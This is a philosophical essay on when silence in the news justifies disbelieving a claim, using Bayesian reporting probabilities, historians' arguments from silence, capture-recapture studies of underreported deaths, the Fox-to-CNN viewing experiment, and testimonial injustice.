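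A high proportion is also easier to reach than it sounds. Imagine a thousand rumours about a council, of which twenty are true, and a newspaper that prints nothing about any of them. For the 980 false rumours, the reader has no evidence and the claim is false, as the principle requires. The principle therefore holds for 98 percent of the rumours, although the newspaper missed all twenty true ones. Pedersen and Kallestrup can reply that their coverage condition also requires the source to track whether the claim is true, which a newspaper that prints nothing does not do. They add that reliability can include beliefs a person might have formed as well as those she did form. One could then ask what the newspaper would have printed if more of the rumours had been true.

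The same point explains why Goldberg asks whether a person is justified in believing the conditional, and not just whether her conclusions tend to be true. Most of Ruth's denials are probably true, because councils seldom sell swimming pools, but she would be right almost as often if she had never opened her paper.

### How far the news spreads, and rumour

Axel Gelfert's requirement of "epistemic penetration" is that news spread beyond the source that first finds it. This matters most to people far from an event. Suppose Nora's brother lives abroad and reads only a national paper. If the council sold the pool, the local reporter would know within a day and Nora within a week, but her brother would hear nothing unless the national paper picked up the story. The local reporter's excellent work therefore doesn't justify her brother in concluding anything from silence.

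Pedersen and Kallestrup agree that news has to spread, but they don't add this as a separate condition. They argue that an inference from absence is good only if it meets their coverage condition, and that one clause of that condition, about making evidence available, already implies the spread Gelfert asks for. This works if "available" means available to the person drawing the inference. Minutes in a binder at the town hall are available to Ruth in some sense, but they don't help her if neither she nor anyone she talks to reads them.

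Even if the reply is correct, it is useful to ask separately how news spreads, because readers tend to know much more about some aspects of their sources than about others. Nora's brother may know from years of experience what the national paper prints, but have no idea which local papers its editors read.

Gelfert also argues that where coverage is poor, rumour may pass on information that people could not get in any other way, so the less one can trust the coverage of official sources, the more one can reasonably trust rumour. Issues in Science and Technology's *Rumors Have Rules* similarly argues that rumour can be especially valuable when official sources have an incentive to hide something, as when an energy company withholds information about pollution. It adds that calling something a rumour does not imply that it is false.

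So Nora can dismiss her neighbour's remark, but Ruth, hearing the same remark from the same sort of neighbour, would do better to ask him how he knows. Her paper's poor coverage makes its silence very weak evidence against what he says, though it doesn't make him any more accurate.

### Checking from the inside

Ruth can't follow this advice if she thinks her paper is as good as Nora's. Some philosophers would therefore say that silence justifies a belief only if the believer can see for herself that her sources deserve her trust. Levy accepts that coverage does not provide this. He finds that unsatisfying too, but thinks people must learn to live with it because they have to trust others about nearly everything. The requirement would also be very hard to meet. To check her paper's reporting on the council, Ruth would need another source on the council, and would then have to check that one.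 She could attend the meetings herself, but she can't do the same for every subject she relies on the news for.

A weaker and more plausible requirement is that she not ignore signs of trouble. On Lackey's account of testimony, as Palermos presents it, doubts that a hearer *ought* to have, given the evidence available to her, can prevent her from gaining knowledge or justification from what she is told, whether or not she has them. The same idea applies to silence. If Ruth's paper had announced in the spring that it was laying off its council reporter, she ought to doubt that she would have read about the pool, even if the thought never crossed her mind.

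She can also test her paper without investigating it. When she learns of a council decision some other way, perhaps because builders arrive at the end of her road, she can check whether the paper had reported it. She can also look in the paper for the result of a vote she knows took place. These tests take little effort, but they can't reveal a decision that nobody she knows heard about.

The inference from silence can interfere with such tests. When a neighbour reports something that isn't in the paper, either the neighbour is wrong or the paper missed it. Someone who always concludes that the neighbour is wrong will never find out that her paper misses things. Jim, the Detroit worker, overheard a colleague describing what the police were doing in Jim's own neighbourhood. He rejected the report because he hadn't read it in his newspaper, even though it was the best evidence he had that the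 newspaper wasn't covering the subject.

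## How much should silence lower the probability of a claim?

Jim, the Detroit worker, could have become somewhat less confident in his colleague's story, without dismissing it, because the *Detroit Free Press* had not printed it. Goldberg's conditional doesn't help him decide how much less confident to be, since a person either accepts "I would have heard about it by now" as a premise or doesn't. With most claims, a person can only think that she would probably have heard, or might have.

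Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives that "probably" a definite weight. It compares the chance of silence if *h* is true with the chance of silence if *h* is false. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that *h* is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of *h* after silence = odds of *h* before × (chance of silence if *h* is true ÷ chance of silence if *h* is false)

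The *reporting probability*, *r*, is the chance that the person would have heard by now if *h* is true, so the chance of silence in that case is 1 − *r*. If *h* is false, there is normally nothing to report, and the chance of silence is close to 1. Silence therefore multiplies the odds of *h* by about 1 − *r*. Someone who gives a rumour a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4. If *r* is 0.9, silence cuts those odds to a tenth, 1 to 40, which is a probability of about 2.4%.

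The answer depends both on *r* and on her *prior*, the probability she starts from:

| Reporting probability | Prior of 1% falls to | Prior of 20% falls to | Prior of 50% falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.8% | 17% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 11% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 1% |

To get from 20% to 5%, she needs a reporting probability of about 0.79. To get to 1%, she needs about 0.96.

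For someone like Ruth, who has a poor newspaper and a prior of 1% for the sale of the pool, the paper's silence lowers the probability only slightly, to 0.8%.

If a source sometimes reports things that did not happen, the chance of silence when *h* is false is below 1. Suppose the office gossip would mention a dismissal 95% of the time if there had been one, and would invent one 50% of the time if there hadn't. His silence multiplies the odds of a dismissal by 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or a tenth, which lowers a probability of 20% to 2.4%. If he never invented anything, his silence would lower it to 1.2%. If he does announce a dismissal, the odds go up by a factor of only 1.9, and 20% becomes 32%. A source that is just as likely to report *h* when it is false as when it is true provides no evidence about *h*, whether it reports *h* or not.

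### A reporting chain

One way to arrive at a figure for *r* is to follow the news from the event to the reader and give each step a probability. Suppose a reader hears that a spill from a factory killed fish in the river last summer, and gives this a 20% chance. If it happened, somebody had to notice the dead fish (0.8), recognise that a chemical had killed them and not the hot weather (0.7), and report it to someone who could publish it (0.6). An editor then had to publish the story (0.7), and the reader had to see it (0.8). Each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones took place, so she can multiply them:

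0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.19

Although each step was more likely than not, she would probably have heard nothing even if there had been a spill. Hearing nothing about the river therefore lowers the probability of a spill from 20% to about 17%.

Now suppose the rumour is that the main bridge in town has collapsed, and each of the five steps has a chance of 0.98. The product is about 0.90, and silence lowers the same 20% to about 2.3%. People easily overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will happen, probably because a single step with a chance of 0.7 seems likely enough.

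Reading more carefully would do little to change this. If the reader were certain to see any article about the river, *r* would rise from 0.19 to 0.24, and silence would lower her probability of a spill to 16% instead of 17%. *r* also can't be higher than the probability of its least likely step. If every other step were certain, the 0.6 probability of reporting would limit *r* to 0.6, and silence would still leave a 9% chance that the spill happened.

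Bayes' rule can combine the newspaper's silence with the word of Jim's colleague. Suppose Jim starts at 20%, and his colleague is three times as likely to tell such a story if it is true as if it is false. Hearing the story should raise Jim's probability to 43%. The newspaper's silence should then lower it to 38% if the paper covers police stops about as well as the river reader's sources cover spills, or to 7% if it covers them as well as her sources cover collapsing bridges. Jim reasoned as though police stops were covered as well as collapsing bridges, but his newspaper's coverage of them was much closer to her sources' coverage of spills.

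All these figures are invented, and nobody should trust a guess of 0.7 to the second decimal place. Still, the exercise makes the reader consider each step separately, and she may find that she has no idea how likely one of them is.

### Delay, copying and repetition

The "by now" in Goldberg's conditional also makes a large difference to *r*. Suppose that half of all the reports that will ever appear do so within six months, and that each month brings the same fraction of the reports still to come. Then only about 11% arrive in the first month (1 − 0.5^(1/6)). For a claim with this delay but a chain as good as the bridge's, *r* is only about 0.10 after one month, and silence lowers a probability of 20% to 18%. After a year, three quarters of the reports have arrived, and silence lowers the same 20% to 7.5%. After two years, silence lowers it to 3.7%. If reporters have to wait for a laboratory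 test or an inquiry before writing, silence in the first month is even weaker evidence than calculated here.

Silence from five newspapers can be much stronger evidence against a claim than silence from one, depending on where they get their stories. Suppose each would report *h* with a probability of 0.6 if it were true. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, and their silence lowers the probability of *h* from 20% to 0.3%. If all five print exactly what a single news agency sends them, they all miss it whenever the agency does. That happens 40% of the time, so their silence lowers the probability of *h* from 20% to only 9%.

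Real newspapers are usually somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the agency picks up 60% of such events and each newspaper independently prints 90% of what the agency sends. Silence from one newspaper then lowers the probability of the claim from 20% to 10.3%. Silence from a thousand lowers it only to 9.1%, because none of them can print a story the agency missed.

When each incident is unlikely to be reported, silence can still be strong evidence against a common hazard, but it is weak evidence against a rare one. Suppose a kettle has a fault that gives people electric shocks, and each shock has a 1% chance of making the news, independently of the others. If the fault has caused 500 shocks, the chance that none makes the news is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A reader who gave a 20% chance to a fault this common can lower it to about 0.2% if she hears nothing. If the fault has caused only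 five shocks, the chance of no coverage is 95%, and her 20% falls only to 19%. At this rate of reporting, it takes about 300 shocks to bring the chance of no coverage down to 5%.

This works only if the 500 shocks are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone who gets a shock blames the wiring in the house, so no report about the kettle ever appears. The chance of silence is then at least 10%, however many shocks there are, and the reader's 20% falls to about 2.6% instead of 0.2%. When many events all go unreported for the same reason, silence about them is hardly more evidence than silence about one.

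### Historians and the silence of documents

Arguing from silence is harder for historians than for newspaper readers, since historians seldom get a late report and many of their sources are lost. John Lange (1966) and Timothy McGrew (2014) each wrote a paper called "The Argument from Silence" on when historians may argue this way. Historians would generally accept such an argument if the writer of a surviving document had set out to list every event of a certain kind and could not have overlooked the one in question. Few documents meet that standard. Duncan (2012) reports in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* that Lange rejects the demand that an argument from silence be conclusive.

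According to Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, Lange thought that historians needed a probabilistic version of the argument, but doubted that they could find the probabilities. A historical event may be the only one of its type, with no similar cases to count. He expected historians to go on relying on their "hunches".

McGrew's version uses three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event if it happened, that he would have recorded it if he noticed it, and that the record, if he made one, would have survived and be known to historians. We multiply them, as with the river. If each is 0.9, silence raises a historian's confidence that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, her confidence stays below 60%.

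McGrew adds that the product is a minimum, because evidence might arrive in some other way. The river reader could have heard about the fish from an angler rather than a newspaper. The product for one route therefore underestimates *r* if there are others, and she should allow for them before deciding that silence is worthless.

Milstead applies the method to a Victorian dispute about the Gospels. Walter Cassels argued in *Supernatural Religion* (1874) that Papias, a bishop in the first half of the second century, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. The evidence was the silence of Eusebius, a later bishop whose history of the church describes many lost works. Cassels thought that if Papias had recognised the Gospel of John, Eusebius would certainly have said so. His critic J. B. Lightfoot pointed out that this combines two arguments from silence. Cassels inferred from Eusebius's silence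 that Papias did not mention the Gospel, and then inferred from Papias's supposed silence that he did not know it.

The chain therefore has six steps, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. Milstead thinks both men were well placed to notice which Gospels the church accepted, and gives each a probability between 0.8 and 0.95 on that step. If all six steps had a probability of 0.95, silence would raise the probability that Cassels is right from 50% to 79%. At 0.6 each, it would raise it to about 51%.

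The doubtful step is the assumption that Eusebius would have recorded such a thing. Lightfoot checked it against early Christian letters that Eusebius describes and that still exist. Clement of Rome's letter to the Corinthians refers openly to Paul's letter to them, but Eusebius mentions only the Epistle to the Hebrews when he describes Clement's use of scripture. Had Clement's letter been lost, someone reasoning like Cassels could have concluded that Clement did not know Paul's letter. This shows that Eusebius left out just the sort of thing Cassels was sure he would include, though it doesn't show that Papias knew the Gospel of John.

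### Investors and passing time

Cassels and Goldberg's friend both concluded too much from silence, but people can also conclude too little. In *No News is News* (2013), Giglio and Shue looked for the second mistake among investors waiting for one company to finish buying another. Their sample contains 3,414 mergers paid for in cash and 1,963 paid for in shares, between 1970 and 2010. They left out deals with a known expiry date, because the meaning of that date passing would be obvious.

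They first estimated, for each week after the announcement, the chance that a merger still pending would be completed that week. This chance is about zero in the first weeks, peaks at about 7% around week 20 for cash deals and 8% in week 25 for share deals, and returns to about zero after a year. The chance that the companies call off the deal stays roughly the same from week to week. So an investor who knows only that the merger is still incomplete after 50 weeks can conclude that it will probably never happen.

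If investors fully took this into account, the target company's share price would already reflect it, and average returns would not depend on how many weeks had passed since the announcement. Giglio and Shue found that returns did depend on this. In cash deals, someone holding the target's shares earned an average of about 0.2% a week just after the announcement and over 0.4% around week 25, after which returns fell sharply. Investors were too pessimistic in the weeks when completion was most likely and too optimistic when it was unlikely. They did adjust for the passage of time, but not enough, since the beliefs that would explain these prices vary over the year by 26% less than the true chances for cash deals and 27% less for share deals.

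Changes in risk could also produce such a pattern, but the measured risks did not rise and fall with the chance of completion. After adjustment for standard risk factors, buying only in the high-chance weeks earned 0.64% a month on cash deals, compared with 0.38% for buying at the announcement and holding. Trading costs took away much of the profit, which helps explain why professional investors had not removed the pattern.

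Giglio and Shue use "no news" to mean what one can learn from time passing, not an absence of press reports. The investors knew that the merger had not yet gone through, but they misjudged how the significance of the delay changes between the fifth week and the fiftieth. A newspaper reader has to make the same kind of judgment, usually without records of five thousand similar cases, and she also has to judge how good her coverage is. The study is therefore good evidence that people can underuse silence even when money depends on it, but it doesn't show that newspaper readers generally do.

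### Testing sources on known events

Lightfoot checked Eusebius against things known from elsewhere, and Ruth could check her local paper the same way. She could also estimate *r* if she had a list of real events compiled independently of the newspaper, by counting how many of them the newspaper reported at the time.

Madureira, Niekler and de Brito did this for landslides in *The Course of News Events* (2026). They took 2,014 landslide disasters in 138 countries from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and searched almost 55,000 German-language news articles about landslides from 2000 to 2024. They counted a disaster as matched if an article about landslides in that country appeared between one day before the disaster's recorded start and five days after it. They matched 42.2% of the disasters and found no match for 57.7%.

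If a German reader saw all of these articles, her *r* for such a disaster would be about 0.42, and silence would lower a 20% prior to 13%. The true *r* could be lower, because the matching used only dates and countries, so an article about one landslide could have been matched to another. It could also be higher, because some reports take more than five days to appear. EM-DAT concentrates on severe events, so coverage of ordinary landslides is presumably worse.

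A finding about how well a source covers one kind of event may not hold for another kind that seems very similar. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a disaster in Africa needed a death toll 40 times higher than one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in US media. An American who checked how well her newspaper covered floods in Romania would learn very little about how well it covers floods in Mozambique.

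She would also need to check many events. A newspaper that reports only three quarters of such events would still report ten out of ten about 6% of the time. To rule out a reporting rate below 0.98 with similar confidence, she would need about 150 reported events in a row. The bridge example assumed a probability of 0.98 for each of its five steps, and hardly anybody has tested a source that thoroughly.

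### Comparing overlapping lists

Often there is no trustworthy list of real events to test against. Two incomplete lists can then serve instead, if different people compiled them. Suppose one list has 120 events, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. Half of the events on the second list are also on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of all events, the first contains about half of all events, so the total is about 240:

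120 × 80 ÷ 40 = 240

The two lists together contain 120 + 80 − 40 = 160 different events out of an estimated 240, so they have missed about 80 and their combined coverage is about two thirds. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals.

*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to deaths from injuries that police inflicted in the United States in 2015. It compares The Counted, a list *The Guardian* compiled almost entirely from local news reports, with the government's record based on death certificates. There were 599 deaths only in The Counted, 36 only in the official record, and 487 in both. An estimated 44 more were in neither, for a total of 1,166, so The Counted contained an estimated 93.1% of the deaths and the official record 44.9%.

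Someone who thinks a rumoured death has a 20% chance of being real, and doesn't find it in The Counted, should lower that chance to about 1.7%. If she doesn't find it in the official record, she should lower it only to about 12%. Silence in the news was much better evidence than silence in the government's statistics, mainly because coroners and medical examiners often failed to mention the police on death certificates.

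The formula requires the lists to be independent, meaning that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists drawn from the same news break this rule and make coverage look higher than it is. Suppose there were 240 events, of which 160 got into the newspapers. Two researchers compile lists of 120 and 80 from those newspapers, each missing different stories at random. They will have about 60 events in common, so the formula gives 120 × 80 ÷ 60 = 160, which is only the number of events in the news. The other 80 could not be on either list, so they don't affect the overlap. The researchers have found 140 different events and will think their coverage is 88%, when it is 58%.

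Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, found this problem in an official estimate of US police killings. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had compared two lists, one of them from the FBI, for 2003–2009 and 2011. It estimated 7,427 killings, of which 2,103 were on neither list. But for the other list, 26 states had relied solely on public media to identify deaths, and victims prominent enough to attract reporters were probably also more likely to be on the FBI list. Lum and Ball worked out how strongly lists of killings depend on each other in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, and applied those values to the American lists. This raised the total to about 10,000 and lowered the two lists' combined coverage from 72% to roughly half.

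Lists from the war in Syria may not overlap in the same way as lists from American police departments. Lum and Ball reply that the values were surprisingly similar across five very different countries. The direction of the correction is more certain than its size, since in their experience most such lists are positively dependent on each other.

The police also supply information for both of the lists that Feldman and colleagues compared, through press releases for one and reports to coroners for the other. Feldman and colleagues therefore made a second calculation using the strongest dependence that Lum and Ball had found. Applied to the totals above, that value would raise the number of missed deaths from 44 to about 112 and lower the coverage of The Counted from 93% to 88%, which is still good. The correction matters less here because The Counted contained nearly every death in the official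 record, so the initial estimate of missed deaths was small.

With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate much of the dependence from the lists themselves. *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets*, by Gargiulo, describes such a project on the armed conflict in Colombia, which used 112 databases from 44 organisations. The project found that, on average, the records missed between 40% and 55% of the homicides, disappearances, kidnappings and forced recruitments.

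Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, used records from international organisations, governments, charities and the media, with a model that allows for the media repeating official press releases. They estimate that the records for 2014 to 2025 contain 53% to 72% of the incidents in which migrants died, but 62% to 81% of the deaths. The share of deaths is higher because the records are more likely to include a large shipwreck than an incident with one or two victims. Hearing nothing about a shipwreck with hundreds of dead last month is therefore stronger evidence that there was none than the figure for all incidents suggests, while hearing nothing about a single drowning is weaker evidence.

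These estimates cover only the chance that an event gets onto a list. Someone who relies on silence also has to account for the chance that she would have seen the list or a report based on it. A more serious limitation is that both methods need events that somebody has already recognised as being of the relevant kind. When a coroner left the police off a death certificate, a local reporter could still connect the death with them, and comparing the lists showed that the official record was incomplete. If neither coroners nor reporters had made the connection, both lists would have been empty, with no overlap from which to calculate how many deaths they had missed.

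## What goes wrong when the news one follows is selective?

Suppose a governor has ten successes and ten failures in a year, and a newspaper that favors her reports nine of the successes and one of the failures. Every report is accurate, but a reader who relies on the paper will think she succeeds nine times out of ten. If he also reasons from silence, he will doubt a colleague who mentions one of the unreported failures, because he will assume that a paper following the governor so closely would have reported it.

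In this example, the paper reports a success with probability 0.9 and a failure with probability 0.1. A reader who gives the colleague's story of a failure a 20% chance of being true, and assumes that the paper covers failures as reliably as successes, will lower that chance to 2.4% when the paper doesn't report it. The reader should lower it only to 18%.

When a newspaper neglects a subject, its readers tend to keep whatever they already believed about it. Suppose a paper never writes about prisons. One reader thinks the local prison is violent, and when she hears that the violence has stopped, she answers that she would have read about it. Another thinks the prison is safe, and when he hears that guards are beating prisoners, he gives the same answer. Both take the paper's silence as support for their beliefs, and at least one of them is wrong. Goldberg's friend was in much the same position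 with world poverty.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In September 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran an experiment on what happens when people see news their usual channel leaves out. PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* summarises their 2025 *Journal of Politics* paper on the experiment. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, the conservative American cable channel, and very little of its rival CNN.

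All 763 participants had said they would watch CNN for pay. Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that participants could choose up to seven prime-time hours a week. A random draw assigned 304 of them to receive $15 an hour for four weeks, while the other 459 got nothing for watching. The paid viewers had to pass short quizzes on the programmes and answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly. They watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022).

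Broockman and Kalla also measured what each channel covered, and the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quotes their counts. CNN devoted 10,251 words to how severe COVID-19 was, and Fox devoted 709. CNN devoted 21,244 words to President Trump's failures to protect people from it, and Fox 2,086. CNN was selective too. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) quotes Kalla as saying that Fox gave about fifteen times as much coverage as CNN to the Abraham Accords, in which Israel normalised relations with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Broockman and Kalla call this kind of selection "partisan coverage filtering". They say they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox if a Democrat had been president.

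The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between the paid and unpaid groups. The figures come from the 2022 working paper, as reported by Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, Fortune (2022) and CJR.

| Belief or attitude | Paid group compared with unpaid group |
|---|---|
| Other countries controlled the pandemic better than the US | 6 points more likely |
| People suffer from long COVID | 5 points more likely |
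| Support for voting by mail | 7 points more likely |
| Joe Biden would end police funding | 6 points less likely |
| Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot | 10 points less likely |
| Containing violent protesters matters more than the coronavirus | 11 points less likely |
| Activists would shoot many more police if Biden won | 13 points less likely |

The first two rows are the most relevant to silence, because they concern facts about the pandemic that Fox hardly mentioned. Watching about 23 hours of CNN led perhaps one viewer in twenty to accept them. The largest differences are on the protests, which Fox covered heavily, so what Fox emphasised may have shaped its viewers' beliefs more than what it left out. This comparison is rough because the number of people who could still change their minds varied by question.

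Views on race, climate change and policing hardly moved, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how people voted. In the published paper, the effects on political attitudes were well under a tenth of a standard deviation, a unit based on how much people's answers normally differ. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), evaluations of Trump fell by about 0.07 of a standard deviation. Attitudes on the issues in the news moved by about 0.05 in a liberal direction, too little to rule out chance.

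The differences were still there three days after the payments ended. Broockman and Kalla surveyed 727 participants again in late November, and Lempinen reports that by then the changes in opinion had faded and most people had gone back to Fox. Kalla was more cautious. He told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive, but that many of the effects appeared to have dissipated.

The experiment measured the effects of watching a different channel, not how often people reject a claim because they would have heard about it. But one survey item came close to Goldberg's conditional: "If Donald Trump did something bad, Fox News would discuss it." The paid group disagreed with this more than the unpaid group did, by 0.20 of a standard deviation, which was much larger than the change in their opinion of Trump. Some of them seem to have learned from a few weeks with a second source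 how much the first one left out. Ruth could never have learned this about her local paper by reading only that paper. Some may just have been annoyed with Fox, which they also rated less favourably. Those who did learn it mostly went back to relying on Fox.

### When nobody believes the witness

A Fox viewer could have learned about long COVID by changing the channel. But Jim, the Detroit worker, could have switched from the *Free Press* to another large newspaper and still read nothing about the police stopping Black drivers. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, calls Jim's condition *coverage-reliance ignorance*. A person has it when injustice prevents her sources from keeping her informed on a subject, she wrongly believes that they do keep her informed, and she therefore draws a false or unjustified conclusion from their silence.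 Goldberg's friend made the same mistake about his sources, but he fits the definition only if some injustice kept the fall in poverty out of the news.

Injustice can stop a story before it gets into a newspaper. Suppose Michael, a Black man in Detroit, tells a reporter what the police are doing. He is more likely than a white resident to know about it, because it happens to people like him. But the reporter distrusts him out of prejudice and never looks into it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this *testimonial injustice*. Kristie Dotson, another philosopher, adds *testimonial quieting*, in which listeners fail to recognise a speaker as someone who could know. Dotson also describes *testimonial smothering*, in which a speaker leaves things out because she expects her listeners not to take them in, so a reporter may never find out that there was a story.

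The papers that would print the story may also fail to reach Jim. Bayruns García gives two historical examples. *Freedom's Journal*, a Black-owned New York paper of 1827 to 1829, printed evidence against a claim in the *New-York Evening Post* that Black people on Southern plantations were mostly contented. In 1892 Ida B. Wells, who edited and partly owned the *Free Speech* in Memphis, challenged the widespread belief that the Black men lynched for rape were guilty. Both papers had less money than their white-owned competitors. A poorer paper is on sale in fewer places, advertises less, looks cheaper and has fewer reporters. Jim might see one and leave it on the stand, thinking that if it were any good he would have seen it elsewhere. This is also an inference from silence, and it keeps him from reading a paper that could have corrected his first one.

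Either obstacle is enough to produce the ignorance, so removing one may not help much. Suppose a reporter would believe Michael half the time, the papers willing to print his story reach a quarter of readers like Jim, and nothing else can go wrong. The reporting probability is then 0.125. If every reporter believed Michael, it would still be only 0.25. This may partly explain why, as Bayruns García notes, some news organisations have hired more diverse staff without a matching change in what they report. Lists that researchers compile from news articles, including most databases of AI incidents, will have the same gaps.

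Jim would also have trouble discovering any of this. He would normally learn about a failing institution in Detroit from the Detroit press, but here the press is the institution that is failing. Black residents could also tell him, but he may not believe them. Bayruns García also cites psychological findings that people cling to the first beliefs they form on a subject and resist evidence that threatens their own group's standing.

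One might object that Jim expected the *Free Press* to cover the news well in general, which it did, so his belief about the police was false but justified. Bayruns García answers that Jim suffers from what José Medina calls *meta-blindness*, meaning that he can't see that there is something he can't see. That explains why Jim never thought about race as a separate subject, but it doesn't show that we should judge his expectation by the paper's coverage of that narrower subject. A simpler answer is that Jim's premise was about police stops. The paper's excellent record on baseball and elections supports that premise only if the paper covers police stops about as well, and Jim had no reason to think so.

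Bayruns García's main examples are imaginary, and the paper doesn't estimate how many such stories the press missed. It makes a good case that injustice makes a whole class of claims less likely to be reported, but measuring the size of that effect would require a comparison of lists like the one for deaths caused by police.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020) distinguished two conditions that people often confuse. An *epistemic bubble* is a set of sources that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Someone who gets her news from friends with similar jobs and politics is probably in one. In an *echo chamber*, members have learned to distrust everyone outside. They may hear outsiders constantly, but they discount what they say.

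When a bubble leaves out the voices that would have reported something, its members are wrong to think they would have heard about it if it were true. The remedy is fairly simple, because nothing prevents them from believing the missing report once it reaches them.

Members of an echo chamber distrust outsiders, so they may hear *h* from them every day and still sincerely say that nobody reliable has reported it. More exposure to outside sources can deepen the distrust. Suppose an outside newspaper reports *h* and a member's trusted sources don't. She concludes that *h* is false and therefore that the newspaper prints falsehoods, so she trusts it less the next time. If her leaders have warned her that outsiders would spread this story, its appearance will seem to prove them right.

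The Fox viewers resembled people in an echo chamber in that they had listened to Trump attack CNN for years and most of them disliked it. Yet they came to accept some of what CNN reported without liking it any better, which suggests that part of their ignorance came simply from not having seen the information. But everyone in the experiment had agreed beforehand to watch CNN for money, and a person deep in an echo chamber, Nguyen's second category, would probably have refused. We can therefore learn little about such people from the result.

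Being in a bubble can also feed the distrust. *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* (2021) combines surveys with web-browsing records and finds that Americans are hostile to the other party's news outlets although they rarely encounter them. It argues that this hostility rests on negative and inaccurate stereotypes, which exposure can correct. Few people get that exposure on their own. PoliSciData's summary of another study by Broockman and Kalla reports that about one American in seven watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and that relatively few of the viewers who share their channel's politics also watch the other side's channels.

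Sheeks's "The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble" (2023) rejects the idea, considered by some philosophers, that a bubble can be good, for instance if the voices it leaves out are mostly wrong. Sheeks seems right, at least about reasoning from silence. Suppose a doctor reads only a careful digest of medical research, which leaves out people who sell garlic as a cure for cancer. She can safely say that if garlic cured cancer she would have heard, because researchers would have tested it and the digest would have reported the result. Leaving out the garlic sellers doesn't weaken her inference, so they were hardly relevant voices. But suppose the digest also leaves out patients' reports of side effects. Most of these may be mistaken, but some side effects come to light only because patients complain. Without the reports, the doctor hears fewer falsehoods, but she also has less reason to conclude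 that a treatment has no side effects when she hasn't heard of any.

Nobody has time to read everything, and a digest that misses a few side effects may still leave her better informed than a week on patients' forums would. She can rely on it as long as she remembers what it leaves out before she concludes that she would have heard about a side effect.

### When someone has just said it

People usually say "I would have heard about it by now" just after somebody has told them that *h* is true. The question is then whether the earlier lack of reports can outweigh the report they now have.

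Not having heard a piece of news before can't always be enough reason to reject it, or nobody would ever learn any news. Sometimes the person telling her is also one of the sources she relies on. If Victoria usually gets the day's events from her co-workers, then a co-worker's remark about Canada may be the report she would expect to receive if there were a war. She can't count on him to keep her informed and also dismiss what he tells her because she hadn't already heard it.

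She needs a reason to think that, if *h* were true, the news would have reached her before this speaker did, or by some other route. Victoria has such a reason if her phone sends her news alerts and the war is supposed to have started yesterday.

Hundleby, in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, holds that the dismissal is partly justified by a hypothetical consideration that both parties share. This restriction seems important. Victoria's co-worker would presumably agree, if she asked him, that a Canadian declaration of war would be all over the news. He would then have to explain why it isn't or drop the claim. But Goldberg did not agree with his friend that newspapers would have reported the fall in poverty, so the friend's remark settled nothing between them, and they should have gone on to discuss what newspapers cover.

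The *paradox of dogmatism*, which Gilbert Harman published in 1973 and credited to Saul Kripke, is a puzzle about why anyone should listen to evidence against what she knows. Suppose Victoria knows at nine o'clock that Canada has not declared war. Any evidence that it has declared war must then be misleading. She doesn't want to be misled, so it seems that she should decide now to ignore any such evidence. At ten o'clock the television shows Canadian tanks driving into Vermont, and because of her decision she ignores the report.

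Harman answered that new evidence can take knowledge away. Even if Victoria knew at nine that there was no war, she may no longer know it once she has seen the pictures of tanks, and then she has no grounds for calling them misleading. Michael Veber treats the paradox as a question about which policy to follow in one's inquiries, and recommends following the argument wherever it leads. On either view, a conclusion from silence is provisional. Victoria based hers on the evidence she had by nine o'clock, and it does not justify ignoring what arrives at ten.

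How far a new report should change a reader's mind depends a good deal on how sure she is that her sources cover the subject well. Suppose Jim again starts at 20%, but thinks the *Free Press* is equally likely to cover police stops well, with a reporting probability of 0.9, or badly, with one of 0.1. As before, a colleague is three times as likely to tell such a story if it is true as if it is false. After one colleague's story and the newspaper's silence, Jim should think it 27% likely that the police are doing this. He should also raise the chance that the paper covers the subject badly from 50% to 61%. If three colleagues tell him independently and the paper is still silent, he should think it 77% likely that the police are doing this and 81% likely that the paper covers the subject badly.

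Suppose Jim is certain that the reporting probability is 0.9. One colleague raises his probability to only 7%, as before, and three raise it to 40%. More colleagues would eventually persuade him, but he would never doubt his newspaper, so he would make the same mistake on the next subject.

A third way of reasoning never corrects itself. Jim hears the first story, decides that he would have read about it if it were true, and forgets it. When the second colleague speaks, he starts again from 20%, uses the same silence as evidence and again arrives at 7%. He can do this a hundred times. Each dismissal looks reasonable on its own, and the mistake appears only when one adds up the stories he has dismissed. If he also decides that each colleague tells tall stories, he is close to building his own echo chamber.

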